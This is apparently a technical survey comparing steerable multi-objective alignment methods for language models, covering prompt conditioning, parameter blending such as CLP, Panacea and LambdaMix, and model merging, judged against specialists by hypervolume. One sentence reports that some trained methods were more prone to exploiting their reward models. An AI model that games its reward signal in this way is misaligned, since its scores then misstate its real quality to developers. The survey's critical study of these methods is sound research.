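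A smaller experiment in the MO-ODPO paper's appendix compares MO-ODPO with specialists trained for five weightings. MO-ODPO performed comparably to specialists trained with online DPO and better than those trained with reinforcement learning. Only the comparison with the online DPO specialists isolates the effect of steerability, because the others also used a different training algorithm. Each specialist trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) and MO-ODPO for two, so each specialist had half as much training, and all five together used 2.5 times as much compute as MO-ODPO. The results come from single runs and appear only in plots, so the gap between MO-ODPO and the online DPO specialists can't be stated precisely.

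He and colleagues compared MOC with a set of specialists, using Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. MOC's hypervolume was 10.22 for harmlessness and helpfulness, against 9.05 for the specialists, and 14.18 for humor and helpfulness, against 6.77. But MOC's figures include outcomes at eleven weightings and the specialists' at only five. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with outcomes in proportion to the weights and the reference point at (0, 0), eleven outcomes cover an area of 0.45, while the five that He and colleagues used cover 0.37. Equally good models would differ by 22% in this example, so MOC's 13% lead for harmlessness and helpfulness may be due entirely to the difference in weightings.

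The number of outcomes cannot explain a hypervolume twice as large on the second pair. Poor training of the specialists is a likely reason, because a specialist trains directly on its weighted reward with the same algorithm, while the steerable model has to learn many weightings. He and colleagues also trained one MODPO specialist, at 50/50, and compared its hypervolume of 3.75 with MOC's 10.22. This comparison is even weaker, because a single outcome, however good, cannot cover as much area as MOC's eleven.

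Neither MOC nor MAESTRO has a published comparison with specialists on three objectives. In three-objective tests, MOC reached a hypervolume of 50.3, compared with 27.6 for Rewards-in-Context, and MAESTRO covered a wider region than Rewards-in-Context and the merged models.

### When the prompt changes little

MOC's steering depends heavily on its penalty term. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the penalty and measured Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the outcomes are in the same order as the requested weightings and about 0 when the order is random. With the penalty, τ was 0.96, meaning that 54 of the 55 pairs formed by the eleven weightings were in the right order. Without it, τ was 0.56, or 43 pairs in the right order. Removing the penalty, which leaves essentially the basic six-step loop, also reduced hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3.

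MO-ODPO steered well in its original experiments but hardly at all when Lee and colleagues reimplemented it. They trained an adapter on Llama-2-7B and tried several learning rates, sampling distributions and KL coefficients, but different weightings still produced similar outcomes. Further epochs improved the outcomes slightly without making them differ more. The original experiments used longer training and updated all the parameters of a larger model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the result depends mainly on how steerable the starting model is, and they attribute the failure to their setting.

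Studies also disagree about reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues found that it produced a less steerable model than online DPO did, while Lee and colleagues found that it produced the more steerable one. The choice of algorithm alone can't explain both results, so the starting model and the length of training are more likely causes. Researchers developed methods that put the weighting into the parameters, such as CLP, partly because of this weakness of prompts.

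A steerable model's outcomes can have a narrow spread because the objectives barely conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order, where 50% would be chance. The figure was 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness, a strong conflict, and about 44% for summary quality and faithfulness, which leaves little to trade off. When they replaced the summary-quality reward model with another, MAESTRO's outcomes collapsed to a single point, but specialists trained for the same weightings spread out only slightly. A developer whose steerable model barely responds to the weighting can check whether the objectives are the cause by training at least two specialists far apart on the front before concluding that the conditioning is at fault.

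### Prompting without training

Lee and colleagues tested whether an operator could skip the training and just state the weighting to a model that already follows instructions. Their starting model, a Llama-2-7B with only supervised fine-tuning, barely changed its responses when given a weighting. When they changed only the prefix for a model that MAESTRO had trained on a different pair of objectives, its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's. The trained model had apparently learned to follow stated weightings in general, even for objectives it had never trained on.

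Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, got a different result with Qwen3-8B, a newer model. They used HH-RLHF prompts, six weightings of helpfulness and humor, and the same two reward models as Lee and colleagues. Prompted without further training, the model generally scored higher than trained methods, including Rewards-in-Context and specialists for each weighting. However, its results were badly distributed across the weightings, while the trained methods produced smooth, evenly spaced fronts.

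Both studies therefore find that prompting alone steers models poorly. They disagree about whether training raises the scores, probably because they started from different models. Qwen3-8B already follows instructions well, so describing helpfulness or humor in the prompt can improve its responses considerably before any further training. The older Llama model had much more to gain from reinforcement learning.

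Luo and colleagues attribute the trained methods' lower scores to a shift between training and test data, which is a little odd because both came from the same dataset. A specialist trained on a reward should score higher on that reward than its starting model. If it scores lower than the starting model with a good prompt, either its training went poorly or it needed the prompt as well. They also report that the trained methods were more prone to exploiting the reward models, which makes the low scores harder to explain.

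*MATO* itself is an attempt to get better steering without training. For every token, it runs the model once with a description of each objective and combines the resulting probabilities according to the weights, along with those from a prompt that states everything at once. It also keeps track of how well the response so far fits each objective, and it shifts weight toward the neglected ones:

new weight of objective k ∝ requested weight × exp(−fit_k / τ),

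where τ here is a constant that controls how far the weights may move. With equal requested weights, τ = 1 and a fit of 2 on one objective and 1 on the other, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. A final step strengthens the combined signal before the model chooses the token. On helpfulness and humor, this gave a much better front than prompting alone, at the price of several model evaluations per token.

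In a separate test, each of 945 questions came with four preferences, and GPT-4o rated how well the responses met them on a scale from 1 to 5. Stating the preferences in the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's average from 3.66 to 4.19, and *MATO* raised it to 4.30, so most of the gain came from the prompt. Because all four preferences had equal weight, the test shows that the model can follow several instructions at once but doesn't show whether it can follow a weighting.

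For an operator with a recent model, the trained methods need to outperform a plain prompt to be worth using. Lee and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, so their result does not show whether the trained methods would still do so with a recent model. Luo and colleagues did not include MO-ODPO, MOC or MAESTRO in their comparison.

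## Models whose parameters depend on the weighting

A model can learn to ignore a weighting in its prompt, and some of the prompt-conditioned models nearly did. A more direct approach is to store several sets of parameters and blend them according to the weighting before the model processes the question. These sets are trained together, unlike the experts that are combined into a merged model.

### Conditional Language Policy

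Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, set out the general scheme, CLP. The developer chooses a part S of the network. CLP keeps M copies of S, one per objective, and a single copy of everything else. At weighting w, the model uses

θ_S(w) = w1 θ_S1 + w2 θ_S2 + … + wM θ_SM.

All the copies start from the reference model. Each training step draws a prompt and a random weighting, builds the blend, generates a response from it and computes the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. The gradient for copy i is the ordinary gradient for the blended network multiplied by w_i. At a weighting of (0.8, 0.2), the first copy's gradient is four times as large as the second's, and at (1, 0) the second's is zero. Each copy therefore learns most when its own objective has the most weight, which makes the copies differ.

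The three versions of CLP differ in their choice of S. Full CLP copies the whole network, so it has the same formula as a rewarded soup and differs only in training. Attention-only CLP copies only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Final-layer CLP copies only the last linear layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token.

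Wang and colleagues trained a T5 model with 220 million parameters, small by current standards, to summarize news articles. They used three rewards: word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE), whether the article supports the summary (factuality), and a learned score for summary quality. Long, detailed summaries score higher on overlap and quality, while short ones score higher on factuality.

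With two rewards, the full and attention-only versions of CLP produced evenly spread fronts, while the final-layer version and a prompt-conditioned model bunched their outcomes together. In one example, the article was about the fiftieth anniversary of a disc jockey's first broadcast. With a weight of 0.8 on factuality and 0.2 on overlap, full CLP wrote that a radio DJ had marked the anniversary. With the weights reversed, it added a first name and a station, both wrong. The final-layer version wrote the same sentence at all three weightings shown.

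Parameter blending was also less sensitive than prompt conditioning to the choice of training weightings. When Wang and colleagues changed the Dirichlet parameter from 1.0 to 0.3, the prompt-conditioned model's fronts changed noticeably, while CLP's stayed broadly the same. Adding the weighting to the prompt made full CLP slightly more steerable on one pair of rewards but little different on another.

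CLP can make the KL penalty adjustable too. Its objective is (1 − κ) r_w − κ KL, where κ can range from a minimum κ0 up to 1, and the model mixes in the reference parameters:

θ_S(w, κ) = (1 − b)(w1 θ_S1 + … + wM θ_SM) + b θ_S,ref, with b = (κ − κ0) / (κ(1 − κ0)).

If κ0 is 0.01, raising κ to 0.1 gives b = 0.91, so the blend is mostly the reference model. In a test with a single reward, blending this way matched the trade-offs of DeRA, which runs two models for every token and takes nearly twice as long. Experimenters could also adjust κ to compare CLP with a specialist at equal KL distance, which would remove one of the main distortions in such comparisons.

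### Where single-objective models win

Wang and colleagues tested CLP with three rewards at 13 weightings and plotted each method's score relative to a rewarded soup. At the three corners, where one reward has all the weight, the soup is the specialist, a model trained for that reward alone, and it beat every version of CLP and the prompt-conditioned model. At the ten intermediate weightings, full CLP consistently beat the soup, and attention-only CLP came close to full CLP.

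The scores in this test include the KL penalty, so they measure exactly what the single-objective models were trained for. Those models also scored higher than CLP even though each trained for a third as many steps. The gap at the corners is therefore hard to dismiss as a measurement artifact.

The results at intermediate weightings are weaker evidence of how CLP compares with specialists, because the soup there is an average of specialists and not a specialist itself. Wang and colleagues trained no specialists for mixed weightings, so CLP may fall short of those as well. CLP does outperform the soup at these weightings, which shows that training on mixed weightings is better than averaging separate specialists afterward. Wang and colleagues also prove that combining separately trained specialists can fail when the best compromise is a response that neither would give.

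Part of the corner gap may come from how the training weightings were sampled. When three weights are drawn uniformly, a given objective gets more than 0.9 of the weight only 1% of the time. CLP therefore trained near each corner for about 300 of its 30,000 steps, while each single-objective model trained at its own corner for all 10,000 steps. MAESTRO, which concentrated its training on compromises, also seemed to do worse than single-objective experts at the extremes. If sampling is the cause, a model that trains at the corners more often should have a smaller gap.

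Wang and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare summaries of 2,000 articles, this time from models with 770 million parameters. Attention-only CLP's win rate was 9.5 percentage points above the soup's, full CLP's was 4.9 points above it, and the final-layer version's was 3.1 points below. The final-layer version is therefore also weaker on a measure other than the training rewards. But attention-only CLP had a larger lead over the soup than full CLP did, although full CLP's front was at least as good, so small differences between fronts may not matter much to someone reading the summaries.

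### Panacea

Copying whole layers is expensive for a large model. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weights inside a single adapter instead. An adapter's update to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple rank-1 matrices, each the product of a column u and a row v, multiplied by a number that sets its strength. These numbers are called singular values. Panacea learns some of them and sets the others from the weighting:

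W(w) = W0 + (σ1 u1v1 + … + σk ukvk) + s(w1 p1q1 + … + wM pMqM).

The first bracket is the same at every weighting and has eight terms in the experiments. The second has one term for each objective, with strength s·w_j. A separate scale s is learned during training for each weight matrix. When Zhong and colleagues instead fixed the scale in advance, at values from 1 to 0.00001, the fronts were much worse.

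Adapting only the attention layers, only the MLP layers or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting all layers, but adapting only the last ten was worse. This result and the failure of final-layer CLP suggest that the weighting has to enter the network early enough for later layers to act on it.

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front, assuming that the adapter has enough capacity to reach the best possible weighted score at every weighting. They call the proof's assumptions easy to satisfy, but a comparison with specialists is meant to test whether one model can reach those scores, so the theorem doesn't settle the question.

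Zhong and colleagues used Panacea to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. They also trained eleven specialists, one for each weighting in steps of 0.1. Panacea's Pareto front was better and smoother than the specialists'. This surprised the researchers, since such specialists are usually treated as the upper bound. They suggested that learning about one objective had helped with the other.

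They did not test that explanation, and they compared Panacea with specialists in only one plot, for one base model. Their runs with three seeds compare Panacea only with rewarded soups. Panacea's advantage over soups also depended heavily on the training algorithm. With reinforcement learning, its hypervolume on that Llama model was 915, against 517 for the soup. With DPO it was 0.322 against 0.319, on a different scale based on how often the model ranks pairs of recorded responses correctly. If sharing parameters across objectives helped in itself, one would expect a clearer benefit under DPO too.

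### LambdaMix

Karouzos and Aletras call their steerable method LambdaMix. It gives each objective a whole adapter instead of one direction:

W(w) = W0 + (a/r)(w1 B1A1 + w2 B2A2 + … + wM BMAM).

In Karouzos and Aletras's experiments, the rank r is 8 and the constant a is 128, so the factor in front, a/r, is 16. Because the weights sum to 1, the formula is the same as CLP's when each copy is the base model plus one adapter. But the only version of CLP they used as a baseline was the prompt-conditioned one, so their results don't show whether LambdaMix improves on blending whole layers.

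Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024) developed the formula in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters* (PaLoRA) for supervised tasks, such as recognizing several properties of a street scene at once. PaLoRA also trains the base network, which learns features useful for every task while the adapters specialize. LambdaMix freezes the base model, so the adapters have to learn anything useful for both objectives.

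LambdaMix does its reinforcement learning with a form of GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. The blended model writes eight responses to a prompt. LambdaMix standardizes their scores separately for each objective, as in a GRPO variant called GDPO, and combines them using the same weights that produced the blend. It then makes the better responses more probable.

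LambdaMix also chooses training weightings much as PaLoRA does. Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that random draws can neglect one task for several steps in a row or move the network abruptly from one extreme to the other, so they start with balanced weightings and move outward on a fixed schedule. Karouzos and Aletras cycle through four targets: the two corners, equal weights and one random weighting. All four start at equal weights and spread out according to a formula, which takes the corner targets past a weight of 0.95 after about 25 of the 500 updates. Nearly half of the training therefore takes place at or near the corners, and a quarter at exactly equal weights. Most of the eleven weightings in the evaluation fall between those that the adapters mainly trained on.

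Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from 2026, using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. One learned model scored helpfulness and another scored harmlessness. The results include three controls, explained below, that use the same two adapters as LambdaMix.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
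| Control: mixture and objective weights both fixed | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |
| Control: only the mixture varies | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Control: only the objective weights vary | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Prompt conditioning | 0.7760 | 0.300 | 0.379 |
| Routed adapters (HoE) | 0.7602 | 0.823 | 0.740 |
| Five GDPO specialists | 0.7409 | 0.450 | 0.633 |
| PRISM | 0.6958 | 0.086 | 0.083 |
| Panacea | 0.6906 | 0.156 | 0.121 |
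| Untrained base model | 0.6850 | 0 | 0 |

LambdaMix's helpfulness span is more than six times that of prompt conditioning. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, while the GDPO specialist scored 5.040 and 7.747. LambdaMix's weighted score was therefore 7.04 and the specialist's 6.39, so the gap (specialist minus LambdaMix) was −0.64.

Some behavior is less even than these averages suggest. When asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, LambdaMix declined at full weight on harmlessness and offered ethical strategies instead. At equal weights, it explained how sellers create a sense of scarcity and warned about fake countdown timers. At full weight on helpfulness, it described misleading "original" prices, with an ethical caveat. The three responses scored 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8 for harmlessness, so the equal-weight response was rated the most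 harmful.

The advantage over specialists also depends on the task. On math problems with formatting instructions, LambdaMix's hypervolume was 0.810, compared with 0.695 for the better set of specialists. On rewriting comments to conceal personal details, it was 0.386, below both sets of specialists (0.415 and 0.426). Without standardizing each objective separately, LambdaMix reached 0.438, above both sets.

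Panacea did hardly better than the base model in this comparison, which is odd given its success in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. The training settings may be responsible. In this version of Panacea, all the singular values and scales start at zero. The default learning rate is one millionth and declines over 500 updates, and each update changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate. If Panacea used that default, its scale could only have grown to about 0.00025. LambdaMix has the same limit on each parameter, but it can change thousands of entries in each B matrix at once. The table is therefore weak evidence against Panacea's design. The same caution may apply to PRISM, a 2026 method that learns a separate branch for each reward and combines the branches' predictions. Karouzos and Aletras reimplemented it with one shared adapter and short learned prefixes, and it also barely differed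 from the base model.

### Why LambdaMix beats its specialists

The controls show that LambdaMix is steerable only if each blend of adapters is trained for its own weighting of the objectives. The first control blends the adapters equally and weights the objectives equally throughout training. Both adapters then receive essentially the same feedback and don't specialize, so changing the blend afterward has almost no effect. Of the other two controls, one varies only the blend during training and the other varies only the objective weights, and their spans are just as small.

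A model can reach a high hypervolume without being steerable. The control with everything fixed reached 0.8203, well above the specialists' 0.7409, even though its eleven outcomes are nearly the same point. A model that cannot be steered therefore achieves about 60% of LambdaMix's lead over the specialists.

This lets us test the explanations for the negative gap. Zhong and colleagues suggest that training on several weightings helps with each of them, which would also fit LambdaMix. But the first control trains only at equal weights, so it is in effect a specialist for that weighting, with two adapters instead of one. Karouzos and Aletras don't report its scores at equal weights, but its hypervolume and spans set a lower limit on them.

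1. For hypervolume, they rescale each score s to (s + 9)/18.
2. An area of 0.8203 requires the control's best helpfulness and best harmlessness, after rescaling, to multiply to at least 0.8203. Two numbers with that product average at least 0.905.
3. Its scores vary by less than 0.01 on this scale across all eleven blends, so its weighted score at equal weights is at least 0.897.
4. Converted back, that is at least 7.15.

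At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 7.04. The two-adapter specialist beat it by at least 0.1 and beat the published specialist by at least 0.75. Each model was run only once, so a difference of 0.1 may be noise, but there is no sign that training on other weightings helped LambdaMix at equal weights. A specialist better than the published one appears to score slightly higher than LambdaMix, as expected from the simple argument about model classes.

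Another possible explanation is the higher rank of two adapters added together. This could explain part of the difference at equal weights, but not the result at full weight on harmlessness, where only one adapter of rank 8 is active. LambdaMix's harmlessness was already 8.622 at a weight of 0.6 and never fell as the weight rose, so it was at least that high at full weight, while no specialist scored above 8.488. Zhong and colleagues also mention preliminary experiments in which an adapter of rank 4 did about as well as training all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. If that holds here, a rank of 8 probably did not limit the specialists.

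Perhaps the specialists learned less in their 500 updates. LambdaMix starts the entries of each A matrix at random values between −0.35 and 0.35, a range Karouzos and Aletras describe only for LambdaMix. Since B starts at zero and changes very little at such a low learning rate, the size of the update BA depends heavily on the size of A. If the specialists started with smaller values in A, they would have stayed closer to the base model, at the corners as well as in the middle. An easy way to test this guess would be to train specialists with LambdaMix's starting values and one or two adapters at each of the five weightings.

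LambdaMix does nearly half of its training at the corners, and at the harmlessness corner it did at least as well as the specialist, as we would expect if CLP's gap came partly from rarely sampling the corners. But if the specialists were under-trained, we can infer little from this about how LambdaMix would compare with good ones.

### Routed adapters

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, argue that a model trained on all weightings cannot be as good at 50/50 as one fine-tuned for 50/50 alone. They support this with a schematic drawing of fronts, not a measurement. LambdaMix outperformed the published specialists, which seems to contradict this claim, but the result of the two-adapter control supports it.

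Their alternative, HoE, keeps the experts separate and learns how to choose among them:

1. Take existing models that were each fine-tuned for one objective. Subtract the base model's parameters and compress each difference into an adapter.
2. Merge these differences in chosen proportions, such as 50/50, and compress the results into further adapters.
3. Train routers for several weightings. A router is a small linear layer in each block of the network that reads the current internal state and scores the nearby adapters. The adapters themselves stay frozen.
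4. When a user requests a weighting, find the nearest stored weightings and combine their routers' scores.

Suppose that HoE has stored (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and a user asks for (0.6, 0.4). The two nearest are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and 0.8 of the first plus 0.2 of the second gives the requested weighting, so their routers' scores count in those proportions. The output of a layer with input x is then

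W0 x + g1(x, w) B1A1 x + g2(x, w) B2A2 x + …,

where the g's are the combined scores. In CLP, Panacea and LambdaMix, the blend depends only on the weighting. In HoE it also depends on the text, so the model can rely on a harmlessness adapter for a dangerous question and hardly use it for a recipe, at the same requested weighting.

Li and colleagues say that HoE needs no model training, which is true of the adapters but not of the routers. The routers are also not trained to maximize the weighted sum of rewards, but to reduce the largest weighted shortfall of any reward from a reference point. This can reach compromises that no weighted sum would select, but it means that a gap in weighted score partly reflects the difference in objectives.

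In Li and colleagues' experiments, HoE's fronts were better than those of the other methods, including specialists trained with MORLHF and MODPO. This result is somewhat at odds with their argument, because if a model fine-tuned for one weighting is the best available at that weighting, a combination of adapters should at most approach its performance.

Karouzos and Aletras built a version of HoE with two adapters trained at the corners and a third merged from them. It was the only method to beat LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.784 against 0.763, and its helpfulness span was 6.11 against 3.74. On the math task it scored 0.558 against 0.529. Before training, Olmo was much further from the front than the Qwen models, with a hypervolume of only 0.367, so HoE's extra training stage may have helped because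 Olmo had more room to improve.

Two of the published figures conflict, which suggests another possible explanation for HoE's lead over LambdaMix on helpfulness and harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras state that HoE and the merged models use the GDPO specialists from the two corners. The linearly merged model's helpfulness rose steadily by 2.95 from one corner to the other, so the two corner models must differ by 2.95. But helpfulness varies by only 0.53 across all five GDPO specialists, including those two. Either one of the figures is wrong or HoE was built from different adapters. If those adapters had more training, HoE's lead on this task may come more from the adapters than from routing. The math results for Olmo show no such conflict, so HoE's lead there is better evidence that routing can help.

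## Merged models

Rame and colleagues published the original merging method, "rewarded soups", in 2023, and many later steerable methods use it as a baseline. The developer trains one expert per reward, averages the experts' parameters in the requested proportions and runs the result as a single ordinary model. Unlike HoE, this method does not require the developer to train routers after the experts are finished.

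Averaging the parameters of two good models could easily produce a useless one, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, two networks that start from different random parameters can learn the same task with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated units. Experts that start from the same pretrained model avoid this problem because fine-tuning moves their parameters only a short way. As long as the experts stay close, the merged model behaves roughly as if it averaged their predictions, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between them. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training to see whether the experts would drift too far apart, but the merged models still worked well on both tasks they tried, news summarization and image captioning.

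### The two hypotheses behind rewarded soups

Let R_k(θ) be the average score on reward k of a model with parameters θ. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses.

1. **Linear mode connectivity.** For every weighting w and every reward k, R_k(w1 θ1 + … + wM θM) ≥ w1 R_k(θ1) + … + wM R_k(θM).
2. **Pareto optimality.** The merged models, taken over all weightings, form a Pareto coverage set, which means that they achieve every outcome on the Pareto front.

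The right-hand side of the connectivity inequality is the average score an operator would get by sending each prompt to an expert chosen at random with probabilities w, so connectivity only requires a merged model to score at least that well. In the hunting example, suppose the helpfulness expert always gives the bare list of animals and the harmlessness expert always refuses. Choosing between them by a fair coin flip averages 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, for a weighted score of 0.55. A specialist for equal weights would give the list with legal advice and score 0.70. A merged model could therefore satisfy connectivity and still score 0.15 below the specialist.

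Pareto optimality is a much stronger claim, because it means that for every weighting, some merged model matches the best possible specialist. The best merging proportions can differ from the requested weighting. For example, if each reward falls with the squared distance from its own expert, but the first falls four times as fast, the best merge for equal weights is 80% the first expert and 20% the second. Rame and colleagues therefore suggest trying several proportions on validation data when merging in the requested proportions does not work well enough. In their captioning experiment, the requested weighting was close to the best proportions.

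"Rewarded Soups" ran its main text tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with adapters trained by PPO. It measured hypervolume as the area between the Pareto front and an ideal point, so lower is better here, unlike in most other studies. On news summaries, the merged models had a hypervolume of 0.367 and the specialists trained for each weighting had 0.340, so the merged models were about 8% worse. On summaries of Reddit posts, the merged models were about 1% better, with 1.176 compared with 1.186 for the specialists. For several other tasks, the paper compared the merged models only with a specialist trained at equal weights.

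These results show that merged models can come close to specialists. They don't establish that merged models are Pareto optimal, since the specialists may not have reached the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues suspect that merged models sometimes win because averaging several training runs reduces random variation. A developer could give specialists the same advantage by averaging several models trained for the same weighting. Specialists did better than merged models in a captioning experiment where training on one reward made the other scores worse. Merging also did less well in image generation when one reward was inversely related to image quality.

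There is also some evidence against the hypothesis that soups are Pareto-optimal. Full CLP, which averages complete models just as a soup does, beat the soup at all ten mixed weightings in Wang and colleagues' three-reward test. Better parameters existed, unless merging the soup's experts in other proportions would have closed the gap. This result shows that a soup can leave a lot of room for improvement, but it does not strictly refute the hypothesis, because the front depends on the training procedure and CLP uses a different one.

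### A good merge that misses the front

Connectivity does not imply Pareto optimality, even when both experts are perfect. Take a model with only two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

R1 = −(x² + 4y²)

R2 = −(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²).

R1 is highest at (0, 0) and R2 at (1, 1), so these are the two experts.

| Model | Parameters | R1 | R2 | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 | −2.50 |
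| Second expert | (1, 1) | −5 | 0 | −2.50 |
| Merged model | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Best model for equal weights | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Connectivity holds for every merge of these experts. A merged model with a share t of the second expert scores −5t² on R1, which is at least as high as the average of −5t from choosing the second expert with probability t and the first otherwise. The same is true of R2 with 1 − t in place of t. But the only merges on the Pareto front are the two experts themselves. The midpoint, for example, scores lower on both rewards than the model at (0.8, 0.2).

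R2 is four times as sensitive to x as R1 is, so x should be close to the second expert's value. The reverse is true of y. Merging uses the same proportions for every parameter, so it can only move x and y together along the line between the experts and cannot reach (0.8, 0.2).

Rame and colleagues derive a bound on this loss for two quadratic rewards like these. Let D be the amount by which each expert beats the other on its own reward, assumed equal for both, and let ρ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities to the same parameter. If the second objective has weight w, the best merged model falls short of the best possible model by at most

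w²(1 − w)²(ρ − 1)² D / (w(1 − w)(ρ − 1)² + ρ).

In the example, D is 5, ρ is 4 and w is 0.5, so the bound is 0.45. This equals the difference between −0.80 and −1.25, which makes the example a worst case for these values. Merging still recovers nearly three quarters of what the best model gains over either expert. If both rewards are equally sensitive to every parameter, ρ is 1 and the bound is zero. At equal weights, the bound is 3% of D when ρ is 2, 9% when ρ is 4 and 17% when ρ is 10, and it never exceeds 25%.

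The bound assumes that each expert has reached the maximum of its own reward and that the rewards are close to quadratic over the distance between the experts. The first assumption failed in one of Rame and colleagues' image-generation experiments, where mixing 10% or 20% of a second expert into the first raised the score even on the first expert's own reward.

A possible remedy is to give each parameter its own mixing proportions, based on how sensitive each reward is to it. In the example, this would put x at 0.8 and y at 0.2, the best model for equal weights. Rame and colleagues consider this promising, but the sensitivities are hard to estimate for networks with billions of parameters.

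### Compromises that neither expert would choose

The quadratic example is about parameters, but merging can also fail because of the responses that the experts have learned to give. Wang and colleagues study this using logit mixing, a related method that combines the experts' output probabilities instead of their parameters. For two experts, the mixed policy is proportional to

π1(y | x)^w1 · π2(y | x)^w2.

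A perfect expert for reward r_i has a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r_i/β). Putting both experts into the formula gives π_ref · exp(r_w/β), the best possible policy for the weighting. In theory, two perfect experts are therefore enough to serve every weighting with no performance gap. This result holds exactly for probabilities of whole responses, but mixing one token at a time only approximates it.

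Real experts are imperfect. Wang and colleagues prove that if each expert is within ε of its best possible score, the mixture's shortfall is at most a constant times

(w1 · C1^w2 + w2 · C2^w1 + 1/p²) · ε.

Here C1 is the largest value of π1/π2 over all the responses that matter, C2 is the largest value of π2/π1, and p is the smallest probability that either expert assigns to any of those responses. Since neither ratio can exceed 1/p, the last term is always the largest. The bound is therefore small only if both experts assign a reasonable probability to every one of those responses. The probability of a particular long response is tiny, so the bound is too large to be useful for a language model.

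A large upper bound also doesn't prove that mixing fails, so Wang and colleagues show that it can fail using a counterexample with one prompt and three possible responses. The first scores 1 and 0 on the two rewards, the second scores 0 and 1, and the third scores 0.75 on both. Without a KL penalty, one expert always gives the first response and the other always gives the second. The third response is best whenever both weights are above 0.25, but the mixture can never give it because both experts assign it a probability of zero.

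The KL penalty changes this. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the three responses equal probabilities. Each perfect expert then gives the compromise about 8% of the time, and mixing them equally raises this to 86%. The result depends on whether training has left the experts with any chance of giving the compromise. An expert trained with a weak penalty, or for so long that it nearly always gives one kind of answer, is poorly suited to mixing even if it scores well on its own.

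Neither the theorem nor the counterexample strictly applies to merged parameters, since averaging two networks might produce a response that neither would give. But merging behaves much like mixing predictions when the experts are close. In Wang and colleagues' test on this toy problem, rewarded soups failed to find the compromise. CLP found it because it had trained on mixed weightings, where the compromise earned the highest reward.

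### Experts trained on mixed rewards

Bone Soups, a method published by Xie and colleagues in 2025, trains each expert on a different mixture of the rewards instead of on a single reward. Lee and colleagues tested it with a weight of 0.7 on each expert's main reward, so with two objectives the experts have weightings of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). A simple way to account for these weightings when merging is to choose proportions that make them average to the requested one. For (0.6, 0.4), this means 75% of the first expert and 25% of the second. For (1, 0), it means 1.75 times the first minus 0.75 times the second, which extrapolates beyond the two experts.

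In the three-response counterexample, both of these experts would choose the compromise, since it scores 0.75 at their weightings and the next best response scores 0.70. If the main weight were 0.8, neither would choose it, and merging would have the same problem as before.

In the quadratic example, merging models trained for intermediate weightings gives a better result at equal weights than merging single-reward experts, but a worse one at the extremes. The best models for (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) are at about (0.63, 0.10) and (0.90, 0.37). At equal weights, their midpoint scores −0.805, which is 0.005 below the best possible score, while the midpoint of the single-reward experts is 0.45 below it. At (1, 0), the proportions above give a score of −0.23, while a rewarded soup scores 0 because it uses the first expert alone.

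Lee and colleagues compared the two merging methods on humor and helpfulness and found that Bone Soups performed better. They also report that its performance is sensitive to the main weight, so a developer may have to train several sets of experts to find a good value for it.

### Merging neighbouring models

Tsoi and Dönmez used MODPO to train six versions of a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and the rest of the weight on harmlessness. For each of the five midpoints between these weights, they averaged the adapters of the two neighbouring models and compared the result with a model trained directly for that midpoint. The Beaver reward model scored helpfulness, and the Beaver cost model scored harmfulness, so a lower cost is better.

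On average, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by 1.11 in reward and 1.18 in cost. Using the nearest trained model instead gave differences of 1.06 and 2.32. These averages exclude the target of 0.5, where merging came closest. With it included, the differences are 0.90 and 0.97 for merging and 1.06 and 2.28 for the nearest model. For comparison, the whole family spans 10.7 points of reward and 15.6 of cost.

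The comparison with the nearest model also depends on an arbitrary rule, because every target lies exactly halfway between two trained weights. Tsoi and Dönmez always chose the lower one. If they had chosen the higher one, the average differences over the same four targets would have been 2.10 in reward and 0.78 in cost. Merging would then have been closer on reward and further away on cost.

Merging showed no detectable difference in five of ten comparisons, versus two of ten for the nearest model. A lack of detectable difference does not establish equivalence.

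These figures are all absolute differences, so they don't show which model was better. The next table gives the scores themselves, and the gap in its last column counts cost as a negative score.

| Weight on helpfulness | Trained directly (reward, cost) | Merged (reward, cost) | Average of the two neighbours' scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22, 2.53 | −0.90, −0.29 | −0.63, −0.14 | −2.47 |
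| 0.3 | 1.24, 5.54 | 1.41, 4.37 | 1.71, 3.96 | −0.87 |
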